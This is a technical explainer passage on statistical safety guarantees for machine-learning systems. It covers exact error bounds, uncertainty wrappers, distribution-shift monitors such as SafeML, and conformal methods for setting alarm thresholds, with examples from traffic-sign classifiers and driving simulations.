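Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because its guarantee holds for every sample size and every error rate. The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, treats the observed error rate as if it followed a bell curve, which works badly when errors are rare. After a test with no errors, the Wald bound is 0%, whatever the sample size. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 1,000 test images, so a bound that should be too low at most 5% of the time would be too low 37% of the time. For this reason, GS and colleagues reject the Wald interval for safety work.

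The Wilson interval is a better approximation, but its coverage can also fall below the stated level. After 1,000 images with no errors, its 95% upper bound is 0.27%, compared with 0.30% for Clopper-Pearson. If the true rate were 0.28%, a test would find no errors about 6% of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson despite its wider intervals, because the paper's safety proof combines many intervals and requires each one to have at least its stated coverage.

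The choice of formula rarely decides whether a system passes. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring industrial images, checks this. In one of its repeated runs, the system failed both of its risk limits, with exact upper bounds of 16.7% and 16.2%. The calculation divided a permitted error probability of 10% between the two limits. Without that division, the bounds fell to 15.7% and 15.2%, and the system still failed both limits.

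Such details can matter in a close case, however. In a test by GS and colleagues, a controller for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of 10,000 runs. They rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, above their limit of 5%. They wanted 90% confidence that the bounds for all nine noise settings held at once, which requires nearly 99% confidence for each. (If each of nine bounds has a 1.1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%. Statisticians call this the union bound or Bonferroni correction.) At 90% confidence for this setting alone, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the controller would have passed.

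### Bounds for learned controllers and language models

Scarbro and Mangal use conservative bounds in a running monitor, which they call a shield. It blocks any action that might be unsafe given a camera system's possible errors. The shield relies on test data showing how often the camera system confuses one position with another. One version uses the best estimates of these probabilities, while another uses the worst case within their Clopper-Pearson intervals. Scarbro and Mangal ran each version 200 times in several simulated tasks, with the threshold that gave the fewest failures. They counted a run as stuck if the shield blocked every available action.

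| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | Best estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Aircraft taxiing | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Best estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The intervals reduced failures by 10 percentage points in both tasks. In the taxiing task, the number of blocked runs rose modestly, but more runs ended safely than before. In the obstacle task, safe completions fell by more than half. The camera system there could report only three different observations for 50 possible situations, so the worst case was nearly always bad.

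The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It is the product of the minimum probabilities of safety at each step, so it shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. With a minimum of 95% per step, the strictest setting in the experiments, the guarantee for a taxiing run of 20 steps is about 36%. At 80% per step, it is about 1%.

For language models, the main obstacle is the computation that sampling requires. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They allowed each method only 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of generated text, enough for 11 to 95 complete answers, depending on their length. None of the answers was harmful, and the upper bounds on that probability ranged from about 4% to 28%.

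Nazeri and colleagues also calculated lower bounds, by searching for harmful answers and adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. These bounds hold with certainty, but the largest was about one in a million. Harmful answers were therefore possible, but the upper and lower bounds on their probability differed by a factor of tens of thousands or more. More samples would reduce the upper bound, at the rate given by the rule of three.

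A record with no events can also support very different claims, depending on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The evaluators want to show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

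### Uncertainty wrappers

A single bound for the whole test set treats a sharp image in daylight and a blurred one in rain as equally risky. Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper to tell such situations apart. The wrapper works outside the classifier and doesn't need access to its inner workings. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, and Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, describe how to build one:

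1. The developers list conditions that could affect the classifier, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each. A rain sensor may do, or a second neural network that recognizes rain.
2. They run the classifier on labelled images and record whether each answer was right. An algorithm then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, which sorts the images into groups with similar error rates. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.
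3. They sort a separate calibration set with the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. New data are necessary because the tree may have picked up accidental patterns in the first set. The developers also remove leaves with too few images by merging them into larger groups.
4. For each leaf, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence.
5. While the system is running, the wrapper measures the conditions, finds the matching leaf and reports its bound as the risk of an error.

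A complete wrapper also estimates the chance that the classifier is operating outside its intended setting, for instance by checking the car's GPS position.

Suppose a tree sorts the 1,000 images of the running example into three leaves:

| Leaf | Images | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| Rain | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Blur | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |

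The single bound of 1.05% is above the car's threshold of 0.8%, so the car would slow down at every sign. With the wrapper, it drives on whenever the view is clear, as it was in 80% of the test images. To have 95% confidence that all three bounds hold, the designer needs about 98.3% confidence in each. The bound for a clear view then rises to 0.75%, which is still below the threshold, so the car drives on.

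Sorting the images into separate leaves means each bound is based on fewer images. The classifier made no errors in rain, but its bound there is five times as high as in clear conditions because the rain leaf has only 100 images. The car will slow down in rain until the developers have collected about 373 rainy images and the classifier has made no errors on them. A more detailed tree would have even fewer images per leaf, and a leaf with 10 images and no errors has a bound of 26%.

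Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples are needed when a system must meet an error limit separately in each of several groups. With a limit of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance that its bound will meet the limit. With fifty groups, each needs 450 because the bounds must hold jointly, which brings the total to 22,500. Far more examples are needed when the true error rate is close to the limit. If it is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

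Decision trees also produce sudden jumps in the bound. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, a change in a pedestrian's distance from 14.9 to 15.1 metres could move the image to another leaf with a very different bound. They tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. All five softened the jumps but were slower and harder for a person to check than a single tree.

### Measuring overconfidence and underconfidence

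Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested wrappers on German traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of about 30 photographs taken as a car approached a sign. They divided the series at random into training, calibration and test sets, and added nine kinds of disturbance to the images, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. For the calibration and test sets, they drew realistic combinations of these disturbances from German weather records and street locations. Each series appeared 28 times under different conditions, cut to 10 consecutive images.

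The classifier misread 7.9% of the single images. Groß and colleagues then let it take a majority vote over all the images of a sign so far, which reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average and 3.7% by the tenth image. The vote needed a risk estimate of its own. They compared four ways to produce one:

- multiplying the risk estimates for the single images, which is correct only if the errors are independent;
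- taking the lowest of the estimates;
- taking the highest;
- building a second wrapper whose tree also considers the history of the series, for example how many earlier answers agree with the vote.

Each leaf of the wrappers held at least 200 calibration images, and the bounds had 99.9% confidence.

To score the estimates, they grouped images with similar estimated risks and compared each group's estimate with its observed error rate. They call the average squared difference, weighted by group size, unreliability. Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate, and underconfidence is the part that comes from estimates above it. For example, if a leaf has a bound of 3% and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time there, the difference is 0.02, and its square, 0.0004, counts toward underconfidence.

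| Risk estimate for the vote | Unreliability | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the estimates | 0.00565 | 0.0056 | below 0.0001 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.00152 | 0.00018 | 0.00134 |
| Highest estimate | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 | 0.01002 |
| Wrapper with history | 0.00101 | 0 | 0.00101 |

The square root of unreliability gives the typical size of the gap between the estimated and actual error rates. The highest estimate was typically off by 10 percentage points, nearly always on the cautious side, although the vote was wrong only 5.6% of the time. The wrapper with history was typically off by about 3 points and showed no overconfidence. In 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee a risk of at most 0.72%. It was safer than the product and much less overcautious than the worst case because it used more information about each situation.

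Underconfidence directly measures how much a conservative estimate overstates the risk, but not whether the overstatement causes a false alarm. A gap of 3 points is harmless unless it pushes the estimate across the threshold.

### Video frames are not independent

The product of the estimates did badly because successive images of a sign share the same dirt, fog and low sun. If the classifier misreads one image, it will probably misread the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example of multiplying probabilities that aren't independent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being in a state in which it succeeds at everything, and otherwise always fails. Each of two steps then has a 1% chance of success. Multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 1%.

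The Clopper-Pearson bound has the same weakness, since it assumes that each test image is an independent trial. Hoeffding's inequality makes the same assumption, and its wider margin does not make up for dependence between images. Suppose the 1,000 test images are 10 frames each of 100 signs, and the classifier either reads all the frames of a sign correctly or misreads them all in the same way. The test then contains only 100 independent trials. With no errors, the bound is 3%, rather than the 0.3% calculated by counting frames. Ten errors would all come from one sign, and the bound would be 4.7% rather than 1.7%.

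Real frames fall in between. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent images is the total number of images divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between errors on frames of the same sign. With 10 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 images are equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the bound after an error-free test is about 1.6%. The safest remedy is to pick one frame of each sign at random and count only those. GS and colleagues avoided the problem by resetting their simulator to a new random state before every run.

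The wrapper experiments don't fully meet the assumption either. The calibration set of Groß and colleagues contained about 110,000 images from only 392 series. Jöckel and colleagues calibrated a wrapper for a blood-cell classifier on 2.3 million cells from 33 blood samples. If one donor's cells look unusual, the classifier may misclassify thousands of them. In both cases the true confidence is probably lower than the 99.9% or 99% used in the formula. The traffic-sign wrapper still showed no overconfidence on 392 unseen series, though these had gone through the same simulated weather.

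## Does the bound still hold when conditions change?

All the bounds so far hold only under the test conditions. The classifier may later be used in a snowy winter, in a foreign country or with a scratched lens. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. After a shift, the true error rate may be below the bound or far above it.

A few hundred labelled images from the new conditions would be enough for a rough new bound. But a car on the road collects images without labels, because nobody records what each sign really showed. Most monitors for distribution shift therefore measure changes in the inputs, and their designers assume that a large change means more errors.

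### What unlabelled images can show

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that unlabelled images alone do not determine the error rate, so any estimate also needs an assumption about how conditions have changed.

For example, suppose that 950 of 1,000 test signs say 50 and the other 50 signs say 80. The classifier confuses 2% of each kind with the other, so it reads 19 of the 50s as 80 and one of the 80s as 50. The car then moves to another region, where the classifier reads half of all signs as 80. At least two explanations fit:

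- The region has many more 80 signs, and the classifier still confuses 2% of each kind. The error rate is still 2%.
- Images that look like an 80 sign have become more common, but the same share of them as before, 19 in 68, really show a 50. The error rate is now 14%.

If the monitor records only which number each image resembles, its data are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and show that a method that is right under one explanation is wrong under the other. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for guarantees that must hold in every class. Stronger guarantees need further assumptions, which can't be checked using only the labelled test data and unlabelled new images.

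The right answers may change while the images stay almost the same. A British speed limit sign looks much like a German one, but gives the limit in miles per hour. A classifier trained on German signs that reads it as "50 km/h" is wrong every time, and a monitor that compares images has little change to detect.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate the error rate in new conditions. If the classifier misreads 0.5% of the test signs, for instance, the developers find the confidence level that 0.5% of the test images fall below. If 3% of the images on the road fall below that level, the estimated error rate there is 3%. In tests on several image collections, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It fails if the classifier remains confident in its errors, as it probably would on British roads.

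A harmless change can also be mistaken for a harmful one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, points out that a monitor can show that a distribution has changed without establishing whether the change matters.

### SafeML, step by step

SafeML is a well-known method for detecting distribution shift without labels. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, introduced it, and Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, adapted it to images of traffic signs. It works with any classifier because it only compares data:

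1. Before release, the developers train the classifier on trusted, labelled data. For each class, they store the distribution of every feature. A feature is a number that describes the input, such as the brightness of one pixel.
2. In operation, the monitor collects a batch of inputs. It has no labels, so it sorts them by the classifier's own answers.
3. The monitor measures the distance between each feature's distribution in the batch and the stored one.
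4. If the distance is small, the car acts on the classifier's answers. If it is slightly above the threshold, the monitor collects more data. If it is far above, the car falls back, for instance by asking the driver to decide.

The distances come from cumulative distributions. For each value *x*, the cumulative distribution *F*(*x*) is the share of images whose feature is at or below *x*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

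*D* = max |*F*_batch(*x*) − *F*_training(*x*)|

If 30% of the training images but 70% of the batch have a brightness of 100 or less, the gap at that point is 0.4, so *D* is at least 0.4. The Wasserstein distance, for a single feature, is the whole area between the curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*_batch(*x*) − *F*_training(*x*)| d*x*

*W* equals the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every training image has a brightness of exactly 100. If every image in the batch has a brightness of 101, *D* is at its maximum of 1, and *W* is also 1. If every image in the batch has a brightness of 200, *D* is still 1 but *W* is 100.

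Small batches can differ from the training data by chance. The version for traffic signs therefore draws 1,000 random samples to estimate a p-value, the probability that data from the original distribution would show a distance at least this large. It ignores distances with p-values of 0.05 or more. The batch in this study held only 15 images, but Aslansefat and colleagues warn that waiting for a batch may still make the method too slow for a sudden change.

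The original paper accepted estimates that overstate the classifier's error, because they raise no safety concern, although they may reduce performance. But its first experiments also produced errors in the dangerous direction. One used artificial data in which no straight line separates the two classes, so a linear classifier does little better than guessing. The estimated accuracies came from the distances:

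| Classifier | Average true accuracy | Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate | Wasserstein estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| Random forest | 99.8% | 93% | 96% |

The estimates were conservative for the good classifier and far too optimistic for the poor one. A third measure, which combined the Wasserstein distance with another distance, estimated the linear classifier's accuracy at almost 99%. These distances describe the data rather than the classifier, which can be poor even on familiar data. The later version requires developers to check that the classifier is accurate before they add the monitor, which prevents this particular failure.

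### Choosing a batch size and a threshold

The method does not specify how many inputs make a batch or how large a distance should set off the alarm. SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe value for either and says experts should choose both for each application. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still lists the choice of threshold as a challenge, though it reports that a German standard on uncertainty in machine learning cites SafeML.

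Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, made an early attempt at a systematic procedure. They trained a classifier on data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which cars had a safe, moderate or dangerous driving style. The dangerous drivers exceeded the speed limit by 30%, ignored every traffic sign and left no gap to the car ahead.

They set the batch size with power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The largest sample size needed for any driving style was 91. They multiplied it by 1.3 for safety and used 120 frames, or 4 seconds at 30 frames per second. These frames are not independent samples, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres while they are collected.

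They first set the threshold at the distance between misclassified test examples and the training data, then raised it in steps of 0.1 standard deviations and counted the alarms at each step. A batch counted as correct if the classifier was right on 80% of the frames (96 of 120), and as incorrect if it was wrong on all of them. With moderate drivers, they found a suitable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. With dangerous drivers, the monitor separated correct and incorrect batches much less well.

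Farhad and colleagues chose total failure as the hazard to keep false alarms low. But this leaves out batches between normal accuracy and total failure, which are the hardest to judge. If accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, the number of errors would triple, and the study doesn't show whether the monitor would raise an alarm. The weaker result for dangerous drivers suggests that even the extremes can be hard to tell apart.

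They also tested the procedure on German traffic signs, where it completely separated right answers from wrong ones. The classifier was originally 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they left one kind of sign out of its training. Most of the errors then involved that sign, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor detects misreadings of familiar signs.

### Replacing the verdict with a measure

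Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, which replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number between 0 and 1. They added artificial fog and frost to traffic-sign images and assembled calibration batches with accuracies from 0 to 100%. They fitted a curve that converts a batch's distance from the training data into an expected error rate. This fills the gap left by the earlier study and lets a designer require more certainty near a school than elsewhere, or feed the number into an uncertainty wrapper.

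They also replaced the power analysis with a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the simulator data, the new method gave a batch size of 140 instead of 120. They used batches of 50 for the traffic signs.

The next results are for an alarm threshold of 0.5, so a false alarm is one on a batch in which the classifier was wrong on less than half of the images:

| Damage to the test images | Measure | Alarms | False alarms | Bad batches missed |
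|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| | Wasserstein | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| | Wasserstein | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Motion blur and poor focus | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| | Wasserstein | 16 | 8 | 0 |

With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, alarm precision fell from 100% under familiar damage to 50% with snow and 62% with blur. The numbers are small, and they imply 12 bad batches for one measure but 9 for the other under the same fog and frost, so minor differences mean little. But they show that a curve fitted to one kind of damage can be wrong for another. The mistakes here were mostly false alarms. Garg and colleagues found that the relation between distance and accuracy varies considerably with the kind of shift, so another kind of damage could cause more misses.

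A fixed threshold did worse than the continuous measure. Farhad and colleagues first reused the Wasserstein threshold from their earlier work. It missed no bad batches, but 353 of its 517 alarms were false. They then chose a new threshold, which missed 100 bad batches and produced 61 false alarms. The continuous measure, with its threshold at 0.4, missed 27 bad batches and produced 20 false alarms.

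### A monitor for a vehicle platoon

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a human-driven one. A classifier reads the speed limit signs. The monitor compares each image with the training images of the class the classifier chose, calculating the Wasserstein distance and a p-value separately for red, green and blue. A Bayesian network, a model that turns uncertain evidence into probabilities, then combines the result with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensor data.

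According to the paper's formula, a reading is unreliable if the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, so one unusual colour is enough. One sentence instead describes an alarm only when all three colours are unusual, but the next sentence agrees with the formula. The difference has a large effect on false alarms. A valid test at this level flags 1% of normal inputs. If the three tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

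1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

The three colours in a photograph usually vary together, so the real false-alarm rate would lie between 1% and 2.97%. If an alarm required all three colours to be unusual, the rate would be at most 1%. For the car that misreads 5 of 1,000 signs, the formula could produce about 30 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all 5 errors, only about one alarm in seven would be justified. Lowering the limit for each colour to 0.0033 would keep the total rate at or below 1%.

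For the two misread signs that Arshadizadeh and colleagues show in detail, all three p-values were zero to four decimal places, so either rule would have raised an alarm. With speed and distance both acceptable, the alarm raised the probability of the most serious state, a critical failure of the classifier, from 4% to 54%. The vehicle then switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without the monitor, the system could misread a sign and report that the vehicle was fully safe while it was speeding.

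These results show that the network responds to an alarm, but not how often the alarm is right. The experiment concentrated on signs that the classifier had misread, so it doesn't provide a false alarm rate. The classifier had read the sign correctly in two of the eight listed cases with an alarm. Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the fallback in these cases non-disruptive, but they didn't measure its effect on the platoon. They also acknowledge that the monitor missed some errors.

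Comparing a single photograph with a whole class may itself cause false alarms. One photograph contains less variety than thousands taken in different light. If the random samples used for the p-value mix pixels from many photographs, almost any photograph could look unusual. A test on many correctly read signs would show whether this happens.

### A guarantee with an unknown term

A different approach starts with a guaranteed miss rate and calculates how much a shift in conditions could weaken that guarantee. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) demonstrates this on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The paper adapts model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, so that a safe fallback is always within reach. For the aircraft,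 the fallback is to brake to a stop.

The monitor gives each image a score for how unusual it looks. To set the threshold, the researchers record trial runs and note the score at the moment when the position estimate first becomes unacceptably wrong. They choose the threshold so that no more than a share δ of these recorded faults would have gone undetected. With *n* recorded faults, the miss rate in operation is then at most

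δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV

TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in calibration and in operation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When TV is 0, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by always raising an alarm.

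Suppose that 10% of the recorded faults happened at night, but 50% of the faults in operation do, and nothing else has changed. The total variation distance is 0.4, so a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5% weakens to at most 45%. The actual miss rate might still be 5%, if the monitor works equally well by day and by night. In the worst case, all the misses happen at night, so the monitor misses half of the night-time faults and the miss rate in operation is 25%. The formula gives 45% because it allows for any change of that size, not just a change in the share of night driving.

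Usually nobody knows how large the term is. To estimate it, developers would need examples of faults in the new conditions, and faults are rare and hard to recognize without labels. Even with examples, comparing images is difficult because two sets of photographs seldom share an identical image. Sinha and colleagues state that no tight limit on the term is possible without further assumptions.

The term disappears if the mixture of conditions stays the same and the researchers collect the calibration data with the same control system. Sinha and colleagues tested this case with a network they had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings and a monitor they then calibrated with 100 runs that included rain, snow and darkness. In 900 further runs with the same mixture of weather, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, and false alarms were close to zero even when the guaranteed miss rate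 was as low as 5%. Because the calibration runs already included the bad weather, the test shows that a few trial runs in a new place can be very useful, but it doesn't show that the guarantee holds in conditions missing from the calibration runs.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two ways to allow for a shift. Robust conformal prediction needs a known limit on the size of the shift, and this limit must be smaller than the permitted error probability. Adaptive conformal prediction works under any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Developers who can obtain a few labels can also test whether the error rate itself has risen, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes.

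### Retraining can weaken an unchanged monitor

The faults a monitor has to detect can also change when developers improve the model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor, which used laser measurements and no machine learning, triggered emergency braking if it detected an imminent collision. They ran each version through the same scenarios until the car crashed or reached its destination, then replayed the runs with the monitor.

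The most informative comparison is between the second version and the fifth, which had more training and was safer on its own:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor's miss rate | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 24% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 43% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 27% | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Fifth | 0.32 | 46% | 0.147 |
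| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 25% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 40% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | Second | 0.74 | 26% | 0.192 |
| Twice both | Fifth | 0.55 | 40% | 0.220 |

In all four settings, the better driver crashed less often than the weaker one when each drove alone, but more often when each had the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for the monitor. The false alarm rate fell slightly, so a team that tracked only false alarms would have missed the increase in crashes.

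If a team had measured the monitor's miss rate with the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth, they would have expected an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four settings. The average in the simulations was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39% too low. Retraining had changed the distribution of faults in the formula above, although the streets and the weather were the same.

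Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen, not how often it does. Their car was still so immature that even the best version, driving alone, crashed about once every two to three kilometres. Unnecessary braking could not cause an accident in their simulation. They conclude that developers must test the model and the monitor together after every change to the model. That takes far more testing than measuring each part separately and multiplying the results, because crashes become very rare once both parts work well.

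## How do designers set the alarm threshold?

A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, so a designer must decide which quantity to fix and let the other follow. One can minimise the expected cost of both errors, cap the miss rate and accept the resulting false alarms, or cap the false alarm rate and accept the resulting misses. For the traffic-sign monitor with four possible thresholds, these approaches lead to three different choices:

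| What the designer fixes | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost, if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 0.4 | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate of at most 5% | 0.1 | 0% | 40% |
| False alarm rate of at most 3% | 0.6 | 40% | 2% |

Minimising cost is suitable when the designer can put a price on each error, such as a warehouse robot dropping a parcel or stopping unnecessarily. If the score is a trustworthy probability of error, the cost rule gives the threshold directly. Otherwise the designer can add up the costs at each threshold, as in the table, and choose the lowest total. That choice depends on the price of each error and on how common hazards are. In the table's example, the lowest-cost threshold would fall to 0.1 if a miss cost more than 350 times as much as a false alarm, or if misread signs were four times as common.

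A cap on misses suits hazards whose harm nobody is willing to put a number on, or for which a regulator has set a limit. The cap does not limit false alarms, so the fallback must be harmless enough to use often. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 catches one more misread sign and adds 350 false alarms.

A cap on false alarms makes sense if the fallback is itself dangerous or expensive, or if operators would switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them. It may also be the only practical option, because designers can easily collect examples of harmless situations but not of hazardous ones, such as the five misread signs in the traffic-sign test.

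### Guaranteeing a miss rate from a few unsafe examples

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, showed that a few dozen examples can be enough. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that judges a new case by its rank among earlier ones. In its simplest form, the procedure for a warning system is as follows:

1. The developers collect *n* situations that turned out to be unsafe. Safe situations play no part in setting the threshold.
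2. They run the monitor on each and note its score, using only information that was available before the outcome.
3. They sort the scores from least to most suspicious.
4. They choose the permitted miss rate α and calculate *k* = α(*n* + 1), rounded down. The *k*-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm at any score that reaches it.

With 19 examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, *k* is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The monitor misses a new unsafe situation only if that situation's score is even lower. If each of the 20 scores, including the new one, is equally likely to be the lowest, the chance of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%. With 18 examples, the chance would be 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is too high, so the monitor could keep its guarantee only by always raising an alarm. Luo and colleagues use a slightly looser bound that requires a twentieth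 example, like the monitor for the taxiing aircraft in the previous section.

They also proved that with too few examples, any rule based on the ranks must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (*n* + 1)α, where *n* is the number of examples and α is the permitted miss rate. With 10 examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rate is at least 45%.

The step from "20 scores" to "1 in 20" relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the old examples and the new situation is equally likely. This is weaker than independence. Suppose a car records ten dangerous moments on one foggy drive, and the calibration examples come from many other drives chosen at random. Each moment may be exchangeable with the calibration examples even though the ten resemble one another. If so, each has at most a 5% chance of being missed, but a monitor that misses one may miss all ten.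 As Luo and colleagues point out, the guarantee may reassure a driver who rarely faces more than one such danger, but it is less useful to a company with a large fleet.

A distribution shift breaks the assumption that the examples used to set the threshold represent what the monitor will face, though developers may be able to collect a few dozen new ones. The threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, so a change in how often unsafe situations occur does no harm. Developers can therefore seek out dangerous situations, as long as these resemble the ones that the monitor will face.

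Luo and colleagues tested the method on recordings of traffic in Boston and Singapore. An existing program predicted where other road users would go, and the monitor warned the driver if the predicted distance to one of them was too small. The researchers took only one trajectory from each 20-second scene to keep the examples exchangeable. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee and the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%. In a second test, the monitor predicted when a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. Capping the miss rate at 5% produced false alarms on 11% of successful grasps, and raising the cap to 10% reduced this to 4%.

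In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to test flights, in which pilots fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with varied aircraft properties until they had 50 unsafe flights. An alarm counted only if it came at least a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration passed its limit. The miss rate again stayed within the guarantee, but the same simulator produced both the calibration and the test flights.

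### What the average hides

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the developers might have collected, so the true miss rate can be higher with any particular set. If the threshold is the lowest of 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that the monitor's true miss rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

A designer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5% needs 59 unsafe examples and again sets the threshold at their lowest score. This is the same calculation as for the 59 reactor simulations. Luo and colleagues compare their method with a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would need about 600 examples even with no misses among them. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from the looseness of that inequality. The average guarantee needs about a third as many examples as the exact calculation.

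The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of hazard. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the ranking rule to two publicly available detectors and 4,306 labelled images. He set the threshold on half of the images, tested it on the other half and repeated this with 200 random splits. Each image's score was the detector's highest confidence that some part of it showed fire or smoke:

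| Permitted miss rate | False alarms, YOLOv8n detector | False alarms, YOLOv5s detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

Lowering the permitted miss rate from 10% to 5% raised the false alarm rate by at most one percentage point, but lowering it from 5% to 1% multiplied the false alarm rate by four or five. The average miss rates met all three limits. At the 5% limit, the detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without flames, but the average still met the limit because they missed almost none that showed both. The misses on smoke alone matter because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, when a warning is most useful. A separate threshold for smoke would address this, but calibrating it would require enough examples of smoke alone.

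### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

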